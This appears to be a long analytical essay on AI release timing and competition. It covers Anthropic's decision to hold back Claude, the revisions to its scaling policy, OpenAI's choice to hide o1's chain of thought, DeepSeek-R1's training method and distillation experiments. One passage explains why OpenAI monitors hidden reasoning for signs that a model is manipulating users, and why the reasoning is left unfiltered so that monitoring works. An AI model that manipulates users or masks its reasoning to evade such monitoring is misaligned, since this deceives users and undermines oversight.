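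The estimate is weakest on when Claude could have been released. Counting from Brown's Slack bot gives nine months instead of three, but a bot used by a few dozen colleagues is far from a public product. Brown's remark about infrastructure suggests a shorter gain. If Anthropic had decided in August to launch and then needed two months to get ready, Claude would have come out at the end of October, and holding it back gained one month. A range of one to nine months is too wide to be very useful, but the middle estimate of about three months is the most natural reading of Amodei's "a few".

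Holding Claude back did not change the rival-arrival date, at least for OpenAI. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, so OpenAI had a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT by about the time Amodei made the decision that Perrigo describes. The frontier date did not change either, because Anthropic had already built Claude and both companies kept building models.

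What Anthropic may have postponed is the start of the rush. By early February 2023, according to the New York Times article in Khaleej Times, OpenAI had a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, Google was working on more than a dozen AI tools, and the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March. If all of that began three months later than it would have, later AI systems may have arrived later too, but by less than three months. Suppose the rush multiplied the field's speed by r. A postponement of D months then delays each later system by:

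D·(1 − 1/r)

During those D months the field works at its old speed and falls D·(r − 1) months of old-speed work behind where it would have been. It then catches up at the new speed, so the loss is divided by r. With a three-month postponement, a rush that doubled the pace would delay later systems by a month and a half. The delay would be one month if the rush raised the pace by half, and about 18 days if it raised the pace by a quarter. It approaches the full three months only if hardly anything was happening before the rush. Nobody knows r, but the field was already very active in 2022, as the finished GPT-4 shows.

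Amodei did not specify which date he meant. "A few months" is about right for how long the public waited to see a good chatbot, but it probably overstates how much later powerful AI will arrive.

### Would Claude have set off the same rush?

All these figures are based on the assumption that releasing Claude publicly in August would have had the same effect as ChatGPT's release in November. If Claude would have gone largely unnoticed, holding it back did not delay anything important.

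There are good reasons to think it might have. OpenAI had been selling models trained to follow instructions since January 2022, and anyone with an API account could have made a chatbot out of them, but the public took little notice. In August 2022 Meta, a much better-known company than Anthropic, released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which flopped. In November Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. Some OpenAI employees expected ChatGPT to flop too, because it ran on what they regarded as an old model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it", in a passage Willison quotes.

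A hit would also have been hard for Anthropic to handle. ChatGPT had a million sign-ups within days, and after two months it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. It broke down often, even though OpenAI had far more staff and years of experience running models for customers. The New York Times reported that the average conversation cost single-digit cents. At five cents per conversation and one conversation per visit, ChatGPT would have cost $250,000 a day to run. Anthropic could have paid this for a while, since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had invested $500 million in it before collapsing in November 2022. But Brown's account suggests that Anthropic couldn't have run the service at that size, and a chatbot with a long waiting list spreads more slowly than one that anyone can use.

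Yet BlenderBot and Galactica failed despite coming from a famous company, and ChatGPT's success astonished OpenAI's own staff, so the developer's name can't have decided which products succeeded. People seem to have wanted a chatbot that was free, easy to use and good enough to be useful, and nobody had offered one before ChatGPT. Anthropic's staff were in awe of Claude, by Perrigo's account, whereas OpenAI's staff were bored by the model behind ChatGPT, so it is hard to argue that Claude would have been too weak to impress the public.

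OpenAI's behaviour in November is better evidence than either comparison. If a rumour about Claude was enough to make OpenAI ship a chatbot in two weeks, a public launch in August would very likely have had a similar effect. OpenAI would have supplied the servers and publicity that Anthropic lacked. The response might have taken longer than two weeks, because OpenAI's chatbot was less finished in August, but it would hardly have taken three months. On this view, Claude could have had this effect without being popular with the public, since it only had to frighten OpenAI, as the rumour did in November.

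If Anthropic had launched Claude at the end of August, it seems more likely than not that the rush would have begun in September or October. On that estimate, holding Claude back delayed the start of the rush by only one to three months.

### How much the testimony is worth

Everyone who has described Anthropic's motive stood to gain from the description. Perrigo reports that many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money. That reputation helps Anthropic hire researchers and get governments to listen to it. Amodei's remark about the cost also makes the company look good, since it implies that Anthropic could have led the consumer market and gave this up on principle.

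Still, there is some evidence that Anthropic did not invent the motive afterwards. The writer Gwern Branwen recalls talking to Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and coming away believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and only after somebody else had gone first. Branwen published this recollection later, but Branwen is outside the company, and the conversation took place before anyone knew what effect ChatGPT would have. Brown's testimony is also more credible because it includes the rather unflattering admission that Anthropic hadn't thought things through.

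Brown's version raises the question of whether Anthropic withheld Claude or merely lacked the infrastructure to launch it. He attributed the missing infrastructure to doubts about launching, so those doubts still held back the launch, even if Anthropic couldn't have served the public by then. Anthropic could also have demonstrated Claude's capabilities without servers for millions of people, by publishing sample conversations or test scores, or by giving a few thousand outsiders access. As a small company that needed money and staff, it had strong commercial reasons to do so. The lack of servers can't explain why it did none of these things.

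A more serious objection is that Anthropic kept training and improving Claude, and sold it as soon as a competitor had gone first. Anyone who thinks the danger lies in the systems themselves can reasonably ask what good it did to hide one for a few months while building the next. Anthropic answered in its March 2023 essay that safety research needs models close to the frontier, so the company has to build them and can be careful only about how it shows them. This is coherent, but it depends on secrecy, and Anthropic kept the secret so poorly that its main competitor found out. The outcome sped up the race more than not building Claude at all would have, though probably less than a high-profile launch in August 2022.

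Amodei called the episode a "one-time overhang", and it was brief. The public got ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude between 30 November 2022 and mid-March 2023, so more than half a year of hidden progress became public in three and a half months.

### What outsiders thought Anthropic had promised

What Anthropic did for the next year fits the policy Branwen described, of never releasing the best model. The first two generations of Claude were weaker than GPT-4, although Claude 2 could read much longer documents than most competitors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's early funders, reportedly also believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier.

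In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Perrigo observed that the company with a reputation for being the most cautious was now selling one of the most advanced models. Some people who had trusted the policy felt that Anthropic had broken its word. When one critic raised this with employees, some answered that the policy had never been an explicit commitment, only roughly what the company had been trying to do a couple of years earlier.

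The written record favours the employees on the narrow point, since Anthropic's 2023 essay did not say that the company would stay in second place. The essay promised to "make every effort" to avoid a situation in which Anthropic's safety research sped up the deployment of dangerous technology. Its next sentence warned against so much caution that safety researchers only ever worked with systems far behind the frontier. But Anthropic also told the public that it had waited for the gap to narrow before deploying its model, and readers could understandably take this for a rule. If Moskovitz and Branwen independently formed the same impression from talking to Amodei, then either he said something close to it or he left room for a misunderstanding that was useful to Anthropic. Neither man has produced a written promise, and the existing accounts don't settle which it was.

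It is also unclear how much good the rule would have done if Anthropic had kept it. A company that always waits for somebody else to go first can delay the first demonstration only by the length of its own lead, and in March 2024 nobody outside the other labs could know how long that was. A strong runner-up also adds to race pressure, even if it never goes first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts corners because the second team is close, and OpenAI's hurry in November 2022 looks much like that. By 2024 nobody would have been surprised that a somewhat better chatbot was possible, so rivals can't have learned much from Claude 3 about what was feasible. Any harm it did came from adding to race pressure, which was already intense.

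### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic did put a different promise in writing in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability and adequate protections weren't ready. This commitment applied regardless of what other labs were doing.

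Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month as Amodei's remark about the few months gained. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei saw in the decision about Claude. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

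What remains is a set of commitments that depend on competitors. The one most relevant to withholding applies when Anthropic is in the lead, and it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model. This means one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The working test in version 3.0 is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
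2. There is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop such a model.

If both conditions hold, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under a separate commitment, if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match those measures and delay until it does.

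In 2022 Anthropic withheld a finished model but kept building, which couldn't move the frontier date. The new clause also covers development, so it could delay that date, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs four months to make its case for safety. It waits four months, the frontier date comes four months later, and Anthropic is still first. If it needs eight months, its obligation ends sometime before the sixth, when its lead is no longer significant, and it may proceed with the safety case unfinished. Bostrom applied the same arithmetic to a lab whose safety mechanism takes six months to build.

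The second condition may be harder to meet, because labs hide their progress from each other. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a chatbot that amazed its own staff and was better than anything the public could use, so it might well have thought it was ahead. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and told almost nobody. A lab that insists on clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models will seldom get it, which makes the clause less likely ever to apply.

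Reactions to the change were mixed. Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had reviewed an early draft. He told TIME that Anthropic had gone into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities, according to a summary of the magazine's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing in a personal capacity. He argued that the old policy had never bound the company as tightly as people thought, because it had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That may be true, but employees had said the same about the frontier promise, which means outsiders had twice relied on a firmer commitment than Anthropic believed it had made.

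Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect in July and does not change the clause about being in the lead. It adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that the commitments don't cover.

Version 3.0 also pushed Anthropic, which had once been careful about showing frontier capabilities at all, to tell the public more about its unreleased models. If Anthropic decided that a model in use inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish a discussion of how that model's abilities changed its risk assessment. A lab following such a rule would signal to competitors that those abilities are feasible, even without releasing the model.

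In November 2026 Anthropic went further and announced a delay in advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI laws and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. News reports differ on what the company had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported a delay in training. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had put off the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported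 that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

Starting training six weeks late should delay Anthropic's next model by about six weeks, unless the company makes up the time. That delays the frontier only if no other lab would have reached the same capability first. Competitors also know about this delay and can plan around it, whereas in 2022 OpenAI had heard only a rumour and assumed Anthropic was about to launch.

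## OpenAI's o1: the model released, its reasoning hidden

In 2022 Anthropic withheld a whole chatbot. OpenAI withheld much less when it announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It let customers use an early version, o1-preview, the same day, but hid the chain of thought. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good as o1 at mathematics, and let anybody read R1's chains of thought in full.

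Hiding o1's chains of thought blocked only one of the several ways rivals could learn from the model. Whether that made a difference depends on how they caught up.

### What OpenAI showed and what it kept

The AIME is a 15-question exam for the best US high-school math students. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then, got 9.3% of the questions right with one attempt at each. o1-preview, an early version of o1, got 44.6%, and o1 got 74.4%. Rivals therefore knew in September how good o1 was, although customers couldn't use it until December.

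OpenAI's graphs of how o1 improved with more training and more thinking time may have interested other labs more than the model's scores did. OpenAI described both improvements as smooth. The graphs plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power again. That is expensive, but other labs could see that the gains didn't stop early.

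OpenAI also published o1-preview's chains of thought for several difficult problems, including a crossword and a chemistry calculation. These samples are too few to train on, but they show that the training produced a model that tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again.

OpenAI kept the training recipe secret, including the data, the way it scored the model's attempts, and the amount of computing power it used. It also hid the raw chain of thought behind the answers to users' own questions. ChatGPT users saw a summary written by a model. Developers who used the API didn't see the chain at all but paid for it by length, which Willison (2024) complained about in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* on the day of the release. OpenAI advised developers to allow about 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less) for the hidden reasoning on each question,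 so the reasoning was often much longer than the answer.

OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the chains of thought, and explained only the first at any length. It wanted to monitor them, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train it to keep its reasoning polite or within company policy. As a result, the reasoning might include things OpenAI would not want customers to see. The second reason was user experience, and the third was "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean that OpenAI didn't want other labs to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop.

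Each of the three reasons supports hiding the chains of thought, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered most. OpenAI admitted that hiding them had disadvantages and tried to make up for these by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in its answer. This helped users and also let competitors see a little of what OpenAI was hiding.

### How soon rivals followed

Several other companies released reasoning models over the next five and a half months:

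| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6% |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | – |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba's Qwen team | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 84 | 74.4% in September, 79.2% for the 17 December version |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | – |
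| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | – |

The scores count one attempt per question. Kimi's score is Moonshot's own figure. The others come from OpenAI's announcement and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper describing its model. A dash means neither document has a figure for that model.

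By this measure, a rival had matched o1-preview by 28 November, 77 days after its release. QwQ's lead of 5.4 points is less than one question on a 15-question exam, so it is safer to say that QwQ matched o1-preview than that it beat it. A rival took 130 days to match the full o1, counting from the day OpenAI published its score, but only 46 days counting from the day customers could use it.

Results on one mathematics exam overstate the rivals' progress. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, o1-preview scored 73.3% and QwQ only 54.5%. R1 scored 71.5%, so even in January DeepSeek's main model was slightly behind OpenAI's September preview. R1-Zero, a rougher version that DeepSeek released together with R1, scored 75.8%. DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release and so could not have been in its training data. R1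 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. Overall, rivals seem to have needed about two and a half months to match o1-preview in competition mathematics, and a little over four months to match it more broadly.

Release dates also depend on when a company was willing to show its model, and competition may have made that earlier. DeepSeek and Qwen both called their first models previews, as OpenAI had, and Google called its model experimental. Some of these labs may have had a half-finished model in September and rushed to release it. The 77 days would then be better evidence of how many rivals were already working on the capability than of how fast rivals can copy it.

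### Where DeepSeek-R1 came from

DeepSeek is the best case to examine because it published its method. The main part of that method is an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek had described in February 2024, seven months before o1's release.

GRPO works by comparing a model's attempts at the same question. The model writes a group of answers, 16 of them in R1-Zero's training, and a simple program checks each one against the known solution. In mathematics a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (there is a further reward for laying out the answer properly). Each attempt then gets an advantage:

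A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is the reward for that attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, often about as big as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing power.

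The algorithm needs no examples of good reasoning. Guo and colleagues applied it directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model previously trained only on text. Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer without anybody asking for this, and it began to check its work and revisit its mistakes. R1 went through a few more stages, mainly to make the reasoning readable and the model useful for other tasks. For these stages, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's chains, which people and another DeepSeek model rewrote in a more natural style.

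This account, in which OpenAI's hidden chains have no obvious role, comes from DeepSeek itself. The Information quoted a person who had spoken to OpenAI researchers and said they suspected some rivals of training on o1's outputs. OpenAI raised similar suspicions about DeepSeek after R1 came out. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, during the journal Nature's peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model's training data included web pages containing text generated by other companies' models.

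Guo and colleagues go further and say that some of those pages held a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. But they also give July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff. If that is right, its training data can't have included text that o1's users posted online after September. The OpenAI text in that data came from older models, and it may have helped the base model in a general way but could not have taught it o1's style of reasoning.

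DeepSeek also ran an experiment that seems designed to answer the accusation. It took Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model, and trained it with reinforcement learning alone. Alibaba had released the model in August 2024, a month before o1, so it can't have been trained on o1's outputs. After DeepSeek's training, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The experiment shows that the method works without o1's outputs, but it can't prove that DeepSeek reached R1's much higher score of 79.8% without them.

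Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he could not be 100% sure that R1 had no OpenAI examples in its training. But he thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough not to need them. Those attempts are better evidence than DeepSeek's denial, which outsiders cannot check because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, though he had commercial reasons to say the opposite. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 also suggests that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's examples, because a second Chinese lab reached a similar score by a similarly simple method at the same time.

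So DeepSeek very probably did not need OpenAI's chains of thought, but it may still have learned something from o1. It had the GRPO algorithm before September 2024. Its GRPO work did not guarantee that a much longer run on a much bigger model would produce o1's kind of reasoning, and o1 was evidence that something like this was possible.

The failures that Guo and colleagues describe show how such evidence could have helped. DeepSeek began with two smaller models, and reinforcement learning "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on the AIME. It saw substantial gains only after moving to much larger models. It also tried and abandoned two more elaborate approaches. One used a process reward model, a second AI that grades every step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, but individual steps were hard to grade reliably. The other was tree search, which DeepMind's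 AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in the board game Go, but text offers vastly more possible continuations than a board game.

A lab that had seen only its own small models fail might reasonably have concluded that the idea was bad. After seeing o1, it would know that the idea, or something close to it, worked, and would look for the fault in its own set-up. The rival discouraged by 12 failed months in the Bayesian example is in the same situation. Guo and colleagues don't date their failures, so it isn't clear whether DeepSeek persevered because of o1 or had got past them before o1 appeared.

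The timetable doesn't settle whether DeepSeek started before o1's release either. The main training run for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took roughly another 80 hours, for a total of less than 12 days. DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. A lab that already had a strong base model, a suitable algorithm and the software to run it could have started the reasoning work in September and finished well before January. R1-Lite-Preview came out 69 days after o1, which makes an earlier start more likely but not certain.

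### What the release told competitors

The view that o1's release helped rivals a great deal comes mostly from an account that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, passed on from a source he described only as credible. According to this account, OpenAI had the improvements behind o1 for some time before releasing it, and its staff believed that other leading companies had worked out something similar. The source said those companies were actually substantially behind, so the release sped them up much more than OpenAI had expected.

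This is second-hand information from one anonymous person, and no company has confirmed it. If it is accurate, it is an unusually clear case of a lab giving away a lead because it didn't know it had one. Greenblatt also concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well until then, despite press reports about the project, which began in November 2023 and called it Q* and later Strawberry. Rivals released nothing comparable during the roughly ten months when they had only rumours, and the first of them did so ten weeks after o1 was released.

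One reader of Greenblatt's account asked what competitors could have learned from o1's release that they had not already learned from the rumours, since OpenAI had not explained how it trained the model. The reply was that the few clues in the release helped a good deal, and that most of them came from people being able to use the model, not from the announcement. It added that other companies weren't very motivated to copy the work before the release, because they did not know how important it was or how good the results were.

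Public statements about o1 gave real clues to how it was built, but they can't have revealed the full method. *Beware of the new scaling paradigm*, a forum post about the release, reproduces a thread in which Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, explained that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model think in a private chain of thought, and that it did better the longer it thought. OpenAI's announcement added that o1 had learned from this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. A careful reader could infer that OpenAI had not programmed these habits in by hand, which rules out some ways of building such a model.

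Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* guessed that o1 was a complicated system in which one part's output fed back into another, closer to "closed-loop control" than anything yet seen in language models. DeepSeek and Moonshot succeeded with a far simpler method that used neither process reward models nor tree search, although DeepSeek, at least, had spent effort on both first. If OpenAI had published its method, rivals would presumably have avoided some of this wasted effort. o1's mystique may even have sent a few of them in the wrong direction.

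Others thought that the release should hardly have mattered. *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, another forum post, argues that the idea behind o1 was obvious. People had known since 2022 that language models reason better when they think step by step, and labs were already using reinforcement learning to make chatbots pleasant and obedient. Combining the two was a natural next step that people often discussed in 2022 and 2023. If the post is right, no competitor needed o1, or even a rumour about it, to think of the idea.

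But the post is framed as a puzzle, because in that case somebody should have done it at scale much earlier. DeepSeek's failures with small models partly explain the delay. When all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, they get the same reward, so GRPO can't use them to teach the model about correctness. A base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can improve it, and the models of 2022 were probably too weak to do so on hard problems. By 2024 several labs had better ones. That could also explain why so many reasoning models appeared within a few months of each other, even if none of the labs learned much from OpenAI.

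An obvious idea can also be very hard to get working. Some commentators in 2024 expected rivals to take a long time to catch up for this reason. Neural networks tend to work a little even when the set-up is badly wrong, so a team can spend months on a flawed version without realising it. The commentators overestimated how long catching up would take, but their description of the difficulty fits what OpenAI's researchers remember. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview from after the release, Brown recalled that the direction had looked promising but that the path "was never clear". The interviewers described the combination of language models and reinforcement learning as a "holy grail" for many leading labs.

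A lab in this position already knows the idea and believes in the goal, but doubts that this approach will reach it. A demonstration gives the lab the reason it lacked to move people and computers away from projects that are already going well.

The best evidence that this happened concerns Anthropic. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that around late 2024 Dario Amodei redirected researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them (*Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*, Daily Sabah, June 2026). Anthropic's first such model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed in February 2025. Amodei had some of the most experienced researchers in the field, many of them from OpenAI, and they almost certainly knew of the idea and the rumours already. If Reuters' sources are right, that knowledge had not been enough to make him redirect them before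 he saw OpenAI's success.

It is less clear what Anthropic would have done otherwise. It might have turned to reasoning models a few months later, when DeepSeek released one or its own researchers had a good result. "Redirected" also suggests that Anthropic changed the amount of effort rather than starting from nothing. Still, Reuters' sources linked the decision to OpenAI's success, which supports Greenblatt's account better than the timing of the releases alone.

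In *Late o1 Thoughts* (December 2024), Alex Irpan of Google DeepMind wrote that any researcher who believed in scaling and had not tried something like o1 since its release was "not a serious person". He noticed much less excitement among ordinary users than among researchers. In a question-and-answer session with OpenAI executives, most people asked about things such as longer inputs, better handling of images and access to the video generator Sora, and few seemed to care about the test scores.

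That makes o1 different from ChatGPT, whose popularity frightened Google. Customers did not rush to o1 in September 2024, and one of its developers admitted that even he struggled to find questions where the improvement was obvious. If o1 made other labs hurry, it did so by convincing their researchers. Scores, graphs and a brief chance to try the model might have been enough for that, even without a general release. Irpan also mentions a talk that Brown gave in May 2024, which went online only after o1's release. Whoever held back the recording apparently understood that the concern was what researchers would learn from it.

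Greenblatt's account and the opposing view are probably both partly right, but about different companies. DeepSeek had been working on reinforcement learning for mathematics since at least February 2024, and o1 may have saved it only a few weeks or months of doubt. Anthropic seems to have had other priorities until o1 changed them. There is evidence about motive for only these two of the rivals in the table, so it would be rash to extend either account to Google or Alibaba.

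### Why OpenAI showed more in February 2025

After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI partly reversed its decision to hide its models' reasoning. In February 2025 it began showing users a fuller version of the chain of thought from o3-mini, then its newest reasoning model, though still not the raw text. Until then, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1*, users had seen only a high-level overview, which made it hard to work out why an answer was wrong.

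TechTalks' tests show why hiding o1's reasoning had become a commercial problem. When R1 made a mistake with messy web data, its chain of thought showed that the fault was in the part of the application that fetched the data, not in the model. When o1 made a mistake, it gave a wrong answer and a vague explanation. TechTalks considered o1 slightly better at the task but found R1 more useful overall, because a developer could see what to fix.

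R1 was also much cheaper. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for o1, while American companies offered R1 for about $7 to $8. OpenAI's o3-mini cost even less, at $4.40, but it was a smaller model and had always been likely to cost less than o1. It is hard to say how far R1 was responsible for each of these changes, since OpenAI had been developing o3-mini before R1 came out. But the timing and the competition make it likely that R1 at least hastened OpenAI's decision in February to show more of the reasoning, which it had hidden in September partly to protect its competitive advantage.

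Around the same time, Sam Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open-sourcing its research, but the company continued to hide the raw chains of thought.

### How much time the hidden chains could have bought

OpenAI had already built o1 and showed its capability, so hiding the chains of thought could not change the frontier date or the first-showing date. It could change only the rival-arrival date. To get a rough upper limit on that change, we can imagine that OpenAI had shown everything.

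If o1-preview's raw chains had been visible from 12 September, a rival that could collect enough of them and train a model on them in a month would have matched o1-preview in mathematics around 12 October. QwQ actually did so on 28 November. On these assumptions, hiding the chains delayed the first rival to reach that level by at most about 47 days, or 39 days if DeepSeek's preview is counted as the first.

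For the full o1, the limit on how long the hidden chains could have delayed a rival is tighter, at about 15 days. Customers could not use the model until 5 December, so nobody could have started copying its chains before then. With the same month of work, a copy would have been ready on about 5 January, 15 days before R1 arrived on 20 January. This calculation assumes that a rival would only imitate. A rival might instead have used o1-preview's chains in the autumn to give its own model a start, then improved it by reinforcement learning. It could then have reached o1's level before December, and hiding the chains would have delayed it by more than 15 days. Copying might also have taken longer than a month, which would lower both limits.

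These are upper limits, and the delay to the leading rivals was probably smaller. If the evidence about DeepSeek is right, the strongest of them did not depend on copying. Some would have preferred their own methods even if they could have read o1's chains of thought. Rivals could also see o1's answers all along, and OpenAI had deliberately included useful parts of the reasoning in them.

Hiding the chains would have made more difference to developers who lacked the skill or the computers to train a reasoning model themselves. Thousands of worked solutions from o1-preview could have saved them months of research. But they too had to wait only until somebody else published chains of similar quality. From the end of November, anybody could download QwQ and generate as many as they liked. R1, released in January, produced better ones and came with an explanation of the method. By then, 130 days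 after o1-preview's release, most developers no longer needed OpenAI's secret recipe. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to September might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another".

OpenAI's decision seems to make more sense commercially than as a way to slow the field. A model's chains of thought are worth copying only while the model is better than those whose chains are public, and each new model OpenAI built was better for a while. This would explain why OpenAI kept o3-mini's raw chains hidden even after R1 had made o1's nearly worthless to competitors.

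## Experiments on training a rival model from another model's outputs

The upper limits on the time OpenAI gained by hiding o1's chains of thought are based on the assumption that a rival could use those chains to train a comparable model within a month. Researchers have tested how much one model can learn from another's outputs, and how much less it learns without the reasoning. Their results are test scores, which are hard to convert into time.

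### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The teacher answers a large set of questions, and the developer saves each question with the teacher's reasoning and answer. The developer then trains the student to produce that reasoning and answer when given the question.

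The student learns by predicting the teacher's text one token at a time. For a question x and a reply made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote, given the question and everything the teacher wrote before it. A token assigned a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, while one assigned a 1% chance adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher wrote tokens to which the student had assigned a low probability.

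A student model can learn very little from a reply that contains only the final answer. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information and doesn't show how it was reached. The student has to get from the question to the answer in one step. A full chain of thought divides the work into thousands of smaller steps, most of which a decent student can already do.

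The teacher's full reasoning also helps a student model learn from questions it never gets right by itself, on which reinforcement learning makes no progress. But the student also copies the teacher's flaws, such as reasoning for much longer than a question needs.

### Small models taught by DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek compared the two kinds of training on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science questions. It trained another on outputs from R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, reinforcement learning brought the first copy only to about the level of Alibaba's own QwQ-32B-Preview. The distilled copy did much better:

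| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview (about the level that reinforcement learning reached) | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The distilled model closed about three quarters of the gap between QwQ and its teacher, R1, in competition mathematics, but less than half of it on the science questions. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond what people can do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A lab that relies on distillation can therefore come close to the leader, but needs something else to overtake it.

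The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which makes distillation look better. That omission is fair for estimating what a copier saves, since the copier doesn't pay to train the teacher, but it would mislead a lab that has no teacher to copy.

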